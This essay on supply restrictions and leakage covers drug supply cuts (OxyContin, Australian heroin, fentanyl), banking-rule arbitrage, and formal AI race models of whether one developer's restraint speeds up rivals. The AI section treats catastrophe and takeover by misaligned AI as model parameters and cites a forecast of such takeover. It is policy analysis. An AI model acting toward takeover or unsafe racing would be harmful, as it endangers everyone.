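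Evans and colleagues then sorted states by how much oxycodone and how much heroin people had used before the change. Heroin deaths rose most in the states that were high on both. In these states, deaths from heroin and other opioids combined rose slightly faster than before, if anything, while in the other states the combined death rate grew more slowly. Nationally, they found no significant change in the combined trend and concluded that a heroin death had replaced each opioid death prevented, an offset share of 1. Their data don't rule out a modest net reduction in deaths, but suggest that the offset was larger where heroin was easy to find.

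Heroin deaths rose sharply in the month after Purdue changed the pill, mainly in the states where people had misused it. Some researchers think the new pill gets too much of the blame. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* cites studies that date the switch to heroin before 2010, and heroin deaths had begun to rise slowly in 2007. But that slow rise doesn't explain why the sharp increase came when it did, or why it came mainly in those states.

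Powell and Pacula later extended the comparison to 2017 and found worse outcomes, as NBER's *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation* (2020) describes. States with more OxyContin misuse before 2010 had larger increases in fentanyl deaths from about 2013, and in cocaine deaths. Powell and Pacula infer that the new pill helped illegal markets to expand and eventually raised total deaths, which would make it a case of backfire. I put less weight on this than on the results for the first few years, because fentanyl mixes easily with the white powder heroin sold in the eastern states and reached them first. By 2017, the states therefore differed in ways that had little to do with OxyContin.

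A later attempt to cut the supply of painkillers did better. About 1% of the doctors who prescribed opioids accounted for nearly half of all doses, according to the American Economic Association's *Targeted supply-side enforcement in the controlled substance market* (2025). Adam Soliman's *Disrupting drug markets* (2025) found that federal crackdowns on "rogue" doctors reduced opioid dispensing in their counties by 10%, and that the reduction grew over time. Many existing users switched to heroin, but overdose deaths fell overall because fewer people started taking opioids.

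### New places and stronger products

Suppressing drug production in one place can make it reappear in another, which drug-policy experts call the balloon effect. The standard example is coca, the plant used to make cocaine. According to United Nations estimates, Peru's coca fields shrank from about 115,000 hectares in 1995 to 43,000 in 2000, and Bolivia's from 49,000 to 15,000, as both governments cracked down. Colombia's grew from 51,000 to 163,000 over the same period, so the total for the three countries barely changed.

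These totals don't prove that the crackdowns caused Colombia's boom, since Colombian traffickers also had their own reasons to grow coca closer to home. *On the Effects of Enforcement on Illegal Markets* (Mejía, Restrepo and Rozo, 2017) makes a better comparison within Colombia. In the 2000s the government sprayed coca fields with herbicide from the air, but it agreed to stop within ten kilometres of the border with Ecuador. The study compared land on either side of that ten-kilometre line and found that spraying one more hectare reduced coca growing by only 0.02 to 0.03 hectares. Replanting doesn't explain the whole shortfall, because some of the spray missed or washed off.

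Enforcement also encourages sellers to switch to stronger products, because a smuggler's risk depends more on the size of a package than on the number of doses inside. The United States banned the sale of alcohol from 1920 to 1933. A truckload of whisky held about ten times as much alcohol as a truckload of beer, and the economist Clark Warburton estimated in 1932 that Americans had cut their beer drinking by about 70% while drinking slightly more spirits.

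Fentanyl is roughly fifty times as strong as heroin, so one kilogram replaces about fifty kilograms of heroin, and making it requires no poppy fields. Montero, Bourgois and Friedman spent years among drug users in Philadelphia and Tijuana. Their 2022 paper, *Potency-Enhancing Synthetics in the Drug Overdose Epidemic*, describes how fentanyl and other strong synthetic drugs displaced heroin in both cities, and links the change partly to the supply networks that already existed on each coast. Enforcement was therefore not the only cause, and fentanyl might have spread without it because it is so cheap to make.

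Until 2019, much of America's illegal fentanyl came from China by post. That May, China banned all fentanyl-type drugs as a class, which stopped chemists from evading the law by altering a molecule slightly. Direct shipments to the United States all but stopped. Chinese firms instead sold the precursor chemicals to Mexican groups, which made the fentanyl themselves. American deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to about 71,000 in 2021. The pandemic probably contributed, so the increase doesn't measure how far the new supply offset the ban, but the ban clearly didn't leave American users short of fentanyl for long.

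### Supply cuts that lasted

In late 2000, heroin became scarce across Australia within weeks. Its price, adjusted for purity, rose by 400% in less than a year and stayed high for many years. Opioid overdose deaths fell by about 60%.

Moore and Schnepel (2021), in *Opioid Use, Health and Crime*, followed 6,886 people in New South Wales whom police had arrested for using or possessing opioids before the shortage. In the first year, charges for possessing cocaine more than doubled in this group, violent offences rose by about 41%, and murder charges rose 24-fold from what must have been a very low base. Researchers who stopped after that year could easily have concluded that the shortage had achieved nothing. Cocaine charges later returned to normal, as did most violent offences by the third year, but the fall in opioid deaths persisted. A rise in deaths from other causes offset only about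 a tenth of that fall, and over eight years the shortage saved the life of roughly one person in 48.

Crime may have kept falling for much longer. *Dual-Edged Benefits of Drug Policing* (Alexeev and Weatherburn, 2026) used 25 years of monthly postcode data and estimated that the shortage raised crime by 8.4% in the first month but had reduced it by roughly 23% by 2019. Many other things affect crime over nearly two decades, so the later estimate is less reliable than the results on deaths.

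It isn't certain that the police caused the shortage. They seized an average of 524 kilograms of heroin a year in the late 1990s, up from 127 a few years earlier, and police sources believed that two groups had brought in most of Australia's supply by shipping container. When those two withdrew, only smugglers using parcels and couriers took their place. But profits were already low, and heroin was harder to get in South-East Asia. Moore and Schnepel can't say how much of the shortage was due to enforcement. Their results show what a lasting cut in supply does, but not whether a government can produce one.

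A similar cut in supply might be harder to achieve with fentanyl. One of the seizures before the Australian shortage was of 357 kilograms of heroin in Fiji. The same number of doses of fentanyl would weigh about seven kilograms and fit in a suitcase.

Prohibition is a more mixed case. Nobody kept reliable records of illegal drinking, so Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, inferred it from deaths from cirrhosis and alcoholism, arrests for drunkenness and admissions to mental hospitals. They estimated that drinking first fell to about 30% of its earlier level, then recovered to 60% or 70% within several years. If the initial fall of 70% was the direct effect, the offset share was about one half. Bootleggers undid a lot of Prohibition's effect on drinking, but Americans still drank much less than before. (Whether this was worth the gangsters and the poisoned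 liquor is a separate question.)

### Why did fentanyl deaths fall?

American deaths from fentanyl and similar drugs peaked at 76,000 in 2023 and had fallen by more than a third by the end of 2024. Drug researchers disagree about why.

Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, argue that overdose deaths fell because of a major disruption to the fentanyl supply, possibly caused by Chinese government action. They combined American and Canadian government data with discussions among drug users on Reddit. Fentanyl became weaker and harder to find across North America in 2023, around the time deaths began to fall. New treatment programmes or more policing in individual American states wouldn't explain why the supply also weakened in Canada.

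Jeffrey Singer, a doctor at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the study excellent but doubts that supply is the whole explanation. In *The Overdose Decline and the Limits of Single-Cause Explanations*, Singer (2026) argues that several causes interacted. In an earlier Cato post, he pointed to safer ways of taking drugs and wider access to naloxone, which reverses an overdose. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* mentions another possibility, that many of the people at greatest risk had already died.

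I think the evidence that fentanyl became scarcer is fairly strong, but the evidence that Chinese government action caused the scarcity is weaker. China's formal controls on three more fentanyl precursors took effect in September 2024, over a year after deaths began to fall, so any earlier Chinese action must have been less public. Deaths fell by nearly half over two years, and that decline has already lasted longer than the methamphetamine market took to recover in the 1990s. If a supply cut explains even half of the decline, it saved many thousands of lives.

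### What drug sellers needed to undo a cut

Heavy users keep buying when the price rises, which makes replacing a lost supplier very profitable. In Australia, heroin cost five times as much after the shortage began. If use fell in line with opioid deaths in the New South Wales group, which dropped by between 36% and 56%, users were spending two to three times as much on heroin as before. Yet no large supplier came back, so high profit wasn't enough to restore the supply. A supplier also had to be able to move heroin in bulk without getting caught, and very few groups could.

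In the United States, many people could buy cold medicine or cook methamphetamine, and the market recovered in months. The DEA's shutdown had a large effect at first because so much of the supply came from two companies. Dobkin and Nicosia warned that that effect would be hard to repeat with cocaine or heroin, whose sources are less centralised.

The price of the nearest substitute probably explains much of the difference between the OxyContin and Australian heroin cases. Heroin was cheaper than OxyContin, and dealers were already delivering it to American suburbs. In Australia, a dose of cocaine or methamphetamine cost 25% to 50% more than a dose of heroin had before the shortage. Australian users could also get methadone, a legal replacement for heroin, for about A$30 a week. Treatment like this reduces the unmet demand that a new supplier could profit from.

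### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI has some of the features that made cuts in drug supply last. Few companies can train a leading model, and training one takes large data centres and specialised chips, which is why governments have tried to control the chips. If a rule stopped one of these companies, a newcomer couldn't replace it within four months using easily bought supplies. An established rival might, since it already has the data centres and staff.

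The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois also don't take any models off the market. A company that publishes a safety framework can keep selling its model, so its customers have no reason to look elsewhere. A rule that delayed a release or withdrew a model would be more like a drug shortage, and many customers could easily switch to a slightly worse model from a company the rule doesn't cover.

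Copying makes AI harder to control than drugs in one respect. Drug users have to keep buying, so a cut in supply keeps affecting them. A trained model is a file, and once a developer has published it or a thief has stolen it, anyone with enough hardware can run it indefinitely and pass on copies for almost nothing. Training is also getting cheaper as researchers find ways to reach the same ability with less computation. This lets more companies train a model as capable as last year's best, in smaller data centres that are harder for a regulator to find.

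## What happened when banking rules met firms that could restructure?

A bank can sometimes legally avoid a rule by rewriting a contract, without relocating. American regulators have been responding to this since at least the 1960s, so banking offers a long record of how firms avoid rules and how regulators try to stop them.

### Deposit ceilings and Kane's cycle

The economist Edward Kane's *Good Intentions and Unintended Evil* (1977) described financial regulation as a cycle. Political pressure leads to a control, firms find ways around it, and regulators extend the control to cover the gaps, which sends firms looking for new ways around it. Kane expected avoidance to grow over time, because people discover better loopholes and tell each other about them.

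His main example was the American ceiling on the interest banks could pay depositors. Congress introduced it in the 1930s because it feared that banks competing for deposits would make riskier loans to pay for them. The ceiling hardly mattered until the late 1950s, when market interest rates rose above it. Banks that couldn't offer more interest then offered free services, cheap loans and household gifts instead, and regulators had to restrict the gifts.

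Large banks also took dollar deposits through branches in London, where the ceilings didn't apply. *Near-Money Premiums, Monetary Policy, and the Integration of Money Markets* (Carlson and Wheelock, 2016) explains that banks at first didn't have to hold reserves against these "Eurodollars" either. The Federal Reserve began requiring reserves against them in October 1969. It removed the ceilings on deposits of $100,000 or more in two steps, in 1970 and 1973.

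Small savers could have earned more by buying Treasury bills, but in 1970 the government raised the minimum purchase to $10,000, partly to keep their money in the banks. Money market funds avoided this minimum by pooling small sums to buy the bills, along with other short-term debt. The first fund opened in 1972. By December 1975 the funds held $3.7 billion, and Kane thought they might double or triple. They grew by over $100 billion between the end of 1978 and June 1981, when Volcker (1981), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, testified to Congress about them. A bank could then pay at most 5.25% on an ordinary savings account, while Treasury bills yielded about 15%.

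Congress had already decided in 1980 to phase out the ceilings, and Federal Reserve History's *Money Market Mutual Funds* (2025) describes the funds as central to that decision. The ceilings were also meant to help home buyers by giving mortgage lenders cheap deposits. Kane cited studies that found virtually no long-run effect on the number of homes, which would put the offset share for housing close to 1.

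Kane was arguing against government control of credit, though, and he chose examples of controls that had failed. A price ceiling is also unusually hard to enforce, because the reward for escaping it grows whenever market rates rise. *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation* (1981) makes his more general claim that bank managers adapt faster than regulators do, and that the gap widens when technology changes quickly. If he was right, AI regulators have more reason to worry than bank regulators.

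### How banks moved assets and kept the risk

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors or lenders lose anything. Under international rules agreed in Basel in 1988, a bank needed capital equal to at least 8% of its assets, weighted by risk. Ordinary business loans counted in full, so $100 million of them required $8 million of capital. Shareholders' money costs more than borrowed money, so banks have a reason to use less of it.

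*Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) describes how banks restructured to avoid a banking rule before the financial crisis. A bank set up a separate company, called a conduit, which bought loans and securities that typically ran for three to five years. The conduit paid for them by selling short-term debt that usually matured within 30 days, and it sold new debt to repay the old. The main buyers were money market funds, which had themselves grown by avoiding a different banking rule.

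The funds wanted safety, so the bank guaranteed the conduit's debt. If it had promised to cover every loss, American regulators would have required as much capital as if the assets had stayed on its balance sheet. But if the bank promised to repay the debt only while the assets were not in default, regulators treated the guarantee as protection against a shortage of cash. They required no capital for it until 2004, and a tenth of the normal amount after that. Banks then defined "default" so that the debt would almost always mature before the assets met the definition, which meant that in practice these guarantees covered the losses too.

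A hypothetical bank has $100 million of business loans and $8 million of capital, the required minimum. It moves half the loans into a conduit and guarantees the conduit's debt. The $50 million in the conduit now counts as only $5 million, so the bank reports $55 million of assets and a capital ratio of 14.5%. It can make $45 million of new loans before the reported ratio falls back to 8%. The bank is then exposed to losses on $145 million of loans with the same $8 million of capital, a true ratio of 5.5%. A 6% loss on those loans would cost $8.7 million and make the bank insolvent, whereas a 6% loss before it set up the conduit would have cost $6 million, which its capital could have covered.

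Regulators had a chance to stop this. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, having hidden debts in similar vehicles, the body that sets American accounting standards told banks to put conduits on their balance sheets. But in July 2004 bank regulators permanently excluded those assets from the main capital calculation. Conduit debt doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007.

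Acharya and colleagues have good evidence that saving capital was an important motive. Banks with less equity relative to their assets used more of the guarantees that saved capital, but not more of the others. In Spain and Portugal, where regulators didn't allow the capital saving, banks sponsored no conduits. Two countries are a small sample, but it is hard to see why else Spanish banks would have stayed out of such a large business.

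On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities, and investors began refusing to buy new conduit debt. Outstanding conduit debt fell by more than a third by December. Investors with the capital-saving guarantee got all their money back, and only 2.5% of all conduit debt defaulted. Acharya and colleagues estimated the banks' losses at $68 billion to $204 billion, assuming the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value.

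This does not prove that capital rules backfired, since banks with no minimum might have held even less capital. But the guarantees cancelled at least nine tenths of the requirement for assets in conduits. The simplest AI equivalent would be for a developer to put its best model in a small subsidiary to stay below a revenue threshold. The American state laws block this move by counting affiliates' revenue.

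### How much lending escaped

The best measurement of leakage comes from Britain, where the regulator set a separate capital requirement for each bank. Between 1998 and 2007 these requirements ranged from 8% to 23%. They applied to British banks and to foreign banks' British subsidiaries, but not to foreign banks' branches, whose home regulators typically required a flat 8%. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) used data on 104 regulated banks and 173 branches to examine what happened when a requirement changed.

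When the British regulator raised a bank's capital requirement by one percentage point, the bank's lending fell by roughly 8% compared with what it would otherwise have been. This result probably isn't explained by bad loans, which can lead a regulator to raise the requirement and a bank to cut lending. The regulator mostly looked at a bank's organisation and reporting systems, and Aiyar and colleagues found almost no link between changes in requirements and recent loan losses.

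Foreign branches that lent to the same industries then lent more, replacing about a third of the lost credit. This offset share leaves out any credit that borrowers got from bond markets or lenders abroad. Aiyar and colleagues argue that these are poorer substitutes, because most lending depends on local knowledge of the borrower.

Lending by foreign banks' branches offset a third of the rules' effect on credit, which mattered if the aim was to slow a credit boom. It did much less to undermine the rules if the aim was to help British banks survive their own losses.

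In 2013, American regulators issued guidance on leveraged loans, which go to companies that already have a lot of debt. Banks hardly reacted until the regulators clarified the guidance in late 2014. Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018) found in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* that the large, closely supervised banks then cut back, and the business moved to lenders that weren't banks. These lenders' volume nearly doubled from its level before the guidance, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Bank report examines the effects of US leveraged lending guidance*. They made more loans but not larger ones, which suggests that they couldn't replace banks entirely.

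The new lenders were no laxer than the banks, but they borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund the loans they were making. This borrowing is the "revolving door" in the paper's title. Kim and colleagues conclude that the guidance did reduce banks' leveraged lending, but they are less sure that it achieved its broader aim of reducing risk in the financial system.

Mortgage lending followed a similar path after the financial crisis, as shadow banks, which lend without taking deposits, won business from banks. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017) compared areas where local banks were more or less exposed to four increases in regulatory burden, including higher capital requirements. Banks retreated most where the burden grew most, and shadow banks partly filled the gap. Using a model of the market, the researchers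 attributed about 60% of shadow banks' growth to regulation and 30% to technology.

That 60% is the part of shadow banks' growth that regulation caused, not the offset share, which is the part of the banks' cutback in lending that shadow banks replaced. If regulation led banks to make 100 fewer loans and shadow banks made 70 of them instead, the offset share for lending would be 0.7, however fast shadow banks were growing for other reasons.

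In *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (2022), Buchak and colleagues found that shadow banks replace banks in mortgages that are easy to sell on. However, shadow banks struggle with loans that the lender has to keep, because they have no deposits to fund those loans.

### Private credit in 2025 and 2026

Private-credit funds have found one way past that limit. They raise money from pension funds, insurers and rich individuals, usually for several years at a time, and lend it directly to companies. By the end of 2025 American private credit had reached $1.5 trillion, equal to about 6% of commercial banks' total assets, according to the Chinese financial news site CFi. Regulation explains only part of this growth, because investors also wanted higher returns during a decade of low interest rates, and many companies like dealing with one lender that can decide quickly.

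In December 2025 two of the three agencies behind the leveraged-lending guidance withdrew it, partly because it had pushed business out of the banks. The deposit ceilings ended in much the same way. Banks had meanwhile found ways to profit from their private-credit competitors. International Banker's *Why Banks Are Teaming Up With Their Private-Credit Rivals* (2026) describes how they earn fees and interest by introducing customers to these firms and lending to the firms themselves.

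Lending to a fund is less dangerous for a bank than guaranteeing a conduit. If a bank lends $60 million to a fund that holds $100 million of loans, the fund's investors lose their $40 million before the bank loses anything. The investors also can't all demand their money back within a month. So some of the risk has left the banks, though outsiders find it hard to say how much. *Even the Federal Reserve has trouble seeing into the nonbank black box* (Vigna, 2026) argues that this lack of information is a problem for banks as they lend more to such firms. Members of Congress questioned regulators about the same risk in June 2026.

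In October Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said that private credit did not seem to pose additional risks to the financial system for now, but that officials needed more information (Volkova, 2026, *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*). Growth had slowed by then, and banks' loans to private-credit firms were lower than at the start of the year. But regulators have proposed lower capital charges on some corporate loans and securitisations, and experts told Volkova (2026, *Proposed bank capital rules could deepen private credit ties*) that this could make financing private credit more attractive to banks.

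### Making the rule follow the loan

The British leak through foreign branches has a fairly direct remedy. Since the financial crisis, the Basel rules have let each country add a countercyclical capital buffer, an extra requirement that it raises in a boom and lowers in a slump. Paul Tucker, then deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in 2011 that such a measure would lose force "if lenders elsewhere are completely free to step into the gap". The Basel rules therefore require reciprocity, which means that foreign supervisors must apply a country's buffer, up to 2.5%, to their own banks' loans in that country. When Britain raised its buffer to 2% in July 2023, a French bank needed extra capital equal to 2% of its risk-weighted British loans, whether it made them from London or Paris.

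The evidence that reciprocity works is mostly indirect, because the British study covers the years before reciprocity existed. Aiyar and colleagues checked whether regulated banks in Britain lent more when a competitor's requirement rose, and found no significant response. They think foreign branches did lend more because their own requirements were lower. If so, reciprocity should stop much of this leakage, although it doesn't apply to lenders that aren't banks.

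Rules can reach those lenders by covering an activity instead of a type of firm. In 1981, Volcker asked Congress for such a rule. Banks had to keep reserves against money that customers could spend at any time, and he wanted the same requirement for such balances "wherever they might be held", including in money market funds. Congress refused after the funds and their regulator persuaded it that the funds were different enough from banks.

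Congress later made a rule of this kind for mortgages. Since 2014 every American mortgage lender, bank or not, has had to check that borrowers can afford their loans. At first lenders also faced more legal risk on certain loans to people whose debt payments exceeded 43% of their income, a limit that regulators have since replaced with a test based on the loan's price. *Regulating Household Leverage* (DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon, 2020) compares loans on either side of the 43% limit and estimates that the rule eliminated 15% of the affected loans and led 20% of the remaining borrowers to take on less debt. Borrowers could not switch to an exempt type of lender, but some could get under the limit by borrowing a little less, which was roughly what the rule was meant to achieve.

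An activity rule can still be a bad rule. After investors ran from money market funds in 2008, American regulators let the funds charge fees or block withdrawals during a panic. When the pandemic began in 2020, investors had a reason to withdraw before a fund could block them, and Federal Reserve History concludes that the possibility of a block made the runs worse. Regulators largely removed the provision in 2023.

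### Blacklisting countries that stay out

Reciprocity needs the cooperation of foreign governments, and some earn money by being lax. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, publishes lists of countries whose controls fall short. Banks elsewhere then check transactions with a listed country more closely or avoid them, so a country that stays out of the system loses business. The task force listed 23 countries and territories in 2000 and 2001 and had removed them all by late 2006, after they had changed their laws.

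Investors react to the lists. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that being placed on even the milder "grey list" reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Julia Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listed countries were quicker to make financing terrorism a crime.

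For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies follow in practice the rules on identifying customers. They posed as customers and emailed thousands of these firms around the world, asking for a company that would hide its owner. Nearly half of those that replied didn't ask for proper identification. But firms in tax havens, many of which had been targets of international pressure, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. The pressure seems to have changed behaviour where governments applied it, though they applied little of it to their own countries. It is much harder to tell whether criminals now launder less money, because nobody has a reliable figure for the total.

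### Are banks safer?

Large American banks raised their common equity, the most reliable form of capital, from about 5.5% of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to about 12% a decade later. Leakage has not undone that increase. When the pandemic hit in March 2020, the banks kept operating while investors rushed to withdraw money from money market funds. But governments were also supporting the banks' borrowers on an enormous scale, so the episode was an imperfect test of the higher capital.

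Silicon Valley Bank is a counterexample, because its risk was badly measured but stayed inside a regulated bank. It failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds, most of which had government backing. The capital rules treated these bonds as nearly free of risk, and the bank didn't have to deduct the unrealised losses from its regulatory capital.

For the financial system as a whole, the gain is smaller and harder to measure. In both 2008 and 2020, the Federal Reserve had to make emergency loans to stop runs on money market funds, which had grown outside the banking rules. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) finds that high capital ratios support euro area banks, but that investment funds and other non-bank firms remain vulnerable to falling asset prices.

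## Does holding back one AI developer speed up the others?

When the British regulator made one bank hold more capital, foreign banks' branches replaced about a third of the loans it stopped making. Many people in AI expect a larger offset if one frontier developer slows down because of a rule or its own caution. They argue that its rivals will race ahead, and that a less careful company will produce the same dangerous systems at about the same time.

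The argument that holding back one AI developer speeds up the others confuses two things rivals might do. A rival can overtake a stopped developer by continuing at its old pace. That is a coverage problem, meaning that the restraint applies to too little of the risky activity. A rival offsets the restraint only if it goes faster than it otherwise would have. The main formal models of AI races mostly predict that rivals would slow down a little, or could have good reason to. But in the model with the most detailed numbers, one developer's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a limit on every developer would.

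### The original race model

Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. A team can improve its chances of winning by cutting safety, though this helps less when μ is large, because capability then counts for more.

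The teams also have a level of enmity, e. At 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the probability of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the probability is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity to 0.5, they choose a safety level of 1 and the risk disappears.

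Surprisingly, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams learn how capable they are. A team that knows it is weak cuts back on safety to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same to stay ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues didn't calculate what happens if one team holds back, but the answer follows from their formulas. Suppose one of the two teams in the 50% case raises its safety to 0.6 and sticks to it, and the other team knows this. The other team is now more likely to win, so it has more to lose from a disaster, and its best reply is to raise its own safety to about 0.56. The race to the bottom happens because each team cuts safety when the other does, and the same response works in reverse when one team adds safety.

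### The price of a month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each decide what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. They use a fixed 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out all three. A developer that gets through the takeoff period early is more likely to win a prize, which represents commercial leadership.

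Delay gives safety researchers time to learn more before each new level of capability arrives, but the world also spends more months with dangerous systems in use. Gan calls the net benefit the value of a month, V, and defines it as the fall in cumulative hazard, H, for each extra month of delay. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). If safety researchers learned nothing from the extra time, V would be negative and delay would only add danger.

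Developers accept another month of delay only if V is high enough. Gan calls the minimum a hurdle, and it depends on who is deciding:

under a common rule: V ≥ r

for a developer in a race: V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

A common rule here means one research share that binds every developer, set to maximise their joint payoff. The other symbols are:

- r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%, which is how much value a payoff loses when it arrives a month later.
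- N is the number of developers, 3.
- π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, 0.5. The developers split the other half equally, whoever wins.
- κ is the advantage of a head start, 0.075. Each month ahead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^0.075, so a year ahead multiplies them by about 2.5.

If all three developers wait together, someone still wins the prize, so a month costs the industry only the 0.25% lost to discounting. A developer that waits alone loses the same 0.25%, plus about 2.5% of its expected payoff because it is less likely to win. It also removes only a third of the hazard that a joint delay would, since the other two carry on. It will therefore wait only if V is at least three times 2.75%:

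3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%, or about 8.3% a month

Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 75%. A developer in the race will not wait unless a month's delay by everyone would lower that probability to about 73%. Under a common rule, a fall to 74.94% is enough.

In Gan's baseline, racing developers spend half their computing power on research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule stretches the period to 69 months and cuts the probability to 6% by reducing research to 0.06% of computing power. Because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, 0.06% at the end of the period is still roughly three times as much as half was at the start. If the rule may add no more than a year, the developers spend 7.7% on research and the probability falls only to 47%.

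### How rivals respond to restraint

Now suppose that only one of the three developers cuts its research to 0.06% and stays there whatever the others do. Its rivals don't speed up. They reduce their research from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. Milder restraint has a similar pattern in Gan:

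| Restrained developer's research | Rivals' research | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if all three held back equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

If the rivals had stayed at 50%, Gan's hazard figures imply that the probability would have fallen to about 61%, so the direct effect of the restraint is 14 percentage points. The effect after rivals respond is 18 points. The offset share is therefore about −0.3, and the negative sign means that the responses add to the effect. One developer's restraint achieves so little here because the other two are still racing, not because they speed up.

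When one of three competitors is almost out of the race, the other two have reasons both to slow down and to speed up. Each one's chance of winning rises from one in three to nearly one in two. Each therefore has more to lose from a catastrophe, which favours caution. But a small lead also changes the odds most when they are close to even, which favours speed.

The balance depends on how the prize, Π, compares with B, the value that each surviving developer keeps whether or not it wins. When one developer in a level race holds back slightly, its rivals slow down if

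Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if Π/B is smaller than that. With two developers the right-hand side is 0, so the rival always slows. With three it is 3, with four it is 8, and with five it is 15. The familiar worry is therefore most justified in a crowded field with a modest prize. Gan's baseline has three developers and a prize three times B, exactly on the boundary. A slight restraint there leaves rivals where they were, and a large one slows them.

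Even where rivals speed up, their incentive to do so grows only slightly. The advantage of a small lead depends on a developer's chance of winning multiplied by its chance of losing. When one of three evenly matched developers drops out, that product rises from 2/9 to 1/4 for each of the others. The part of the hurdle that comes from the contest can therefore rise by at most an eighth. This might still matter, because research shares in the model are sensitive to the hurdle. The rivals cut their share from 50% to 35% when their hurdle falls from 8.3% to about 7.5%.

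The biggest omission from Gan's model is the money developers earn from serving customers. Without it, a restrained developer can't lose customers to a rival that then spends the revenue on a new data centre, which is probably the main way a real rival would speed up. Each developer in the model also picks one research share and keeps it, so none can respond when a rival's pace changes.

Because of this, a voluntary pledge by all three to go slowly would fail in the model, as each would gain by breaking it. The White House accord includes no such pledge, since it doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

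### If the danger is smaller

The 75% is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 18 months, from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a group that forecasts AI progress. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, and then chose κ to produce that result. The calculation therefore shows how much a common rule would change if developers were racing at that speed, but it can't show that they are racing.

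Gan repeated the exercise with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, the figure that the team Samotsvety Forecasting gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. A racing developer's hurdle is then 1.7% a month, which is 6.9 times the hurdle under a common rule, compared with 33 times in the original exercise. A common rule cuts the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

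Competition for the prize also explains less of the gap in the 25% case than in the 75% case. Developers in the model go too fast partly because each wants the prize and partly because each ignores the losses that a catastrophe would impose on the others. The share attributed to each cause depends on which is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap in the 75% case and 44% in the 25% case.

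In surveys, AI researchers put the median probability of catastrophe at 5% to 10%. At 10%, a month's delay from full speed is worth 0.63%, less than the 0.75% a developer would demand with no prize to win. So even with no contest for leadership, developers would go faster than Gan assumes. Someone who thinks the risk is about 10% should therefore expect less from ending the race than someone who thinks it is 75%, but not because rivals would undo the effort.

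### Fewer or more competitors

Adding competitors makes the race worse in most of these models. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two developers. It rises to 81% with four or five, because they all then spend as much on research as the model allows.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result from different assumptions. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes into speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects to end up worse off. They still try to win because staying out wouldn't protect a firm from a disaster that another firm causes.

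In this model, if one firm credibly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, and every firm can end up better off, according to a university summary (UChicago Harris, 2026). A credible commitment is hard to make, though. Rivals have little reason to change their plans if the firm can quietly resume full speed next month.

Rivals may be waiting for another developer to go first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to release AI too early, but that firms may also delay to learn from a rival's experience. If the developer that would have gone first holds back, the others can't learn from its release. Whether they then wait longer or take the risk themselves will depend on how much they gain by being first.

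### When developers can react to each other

In Gan's model, developers can't punish a rival for breaking a pledge, but real companies can change course. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. They ask when purely self-interested firms would keep to a safe pace without government involvement.

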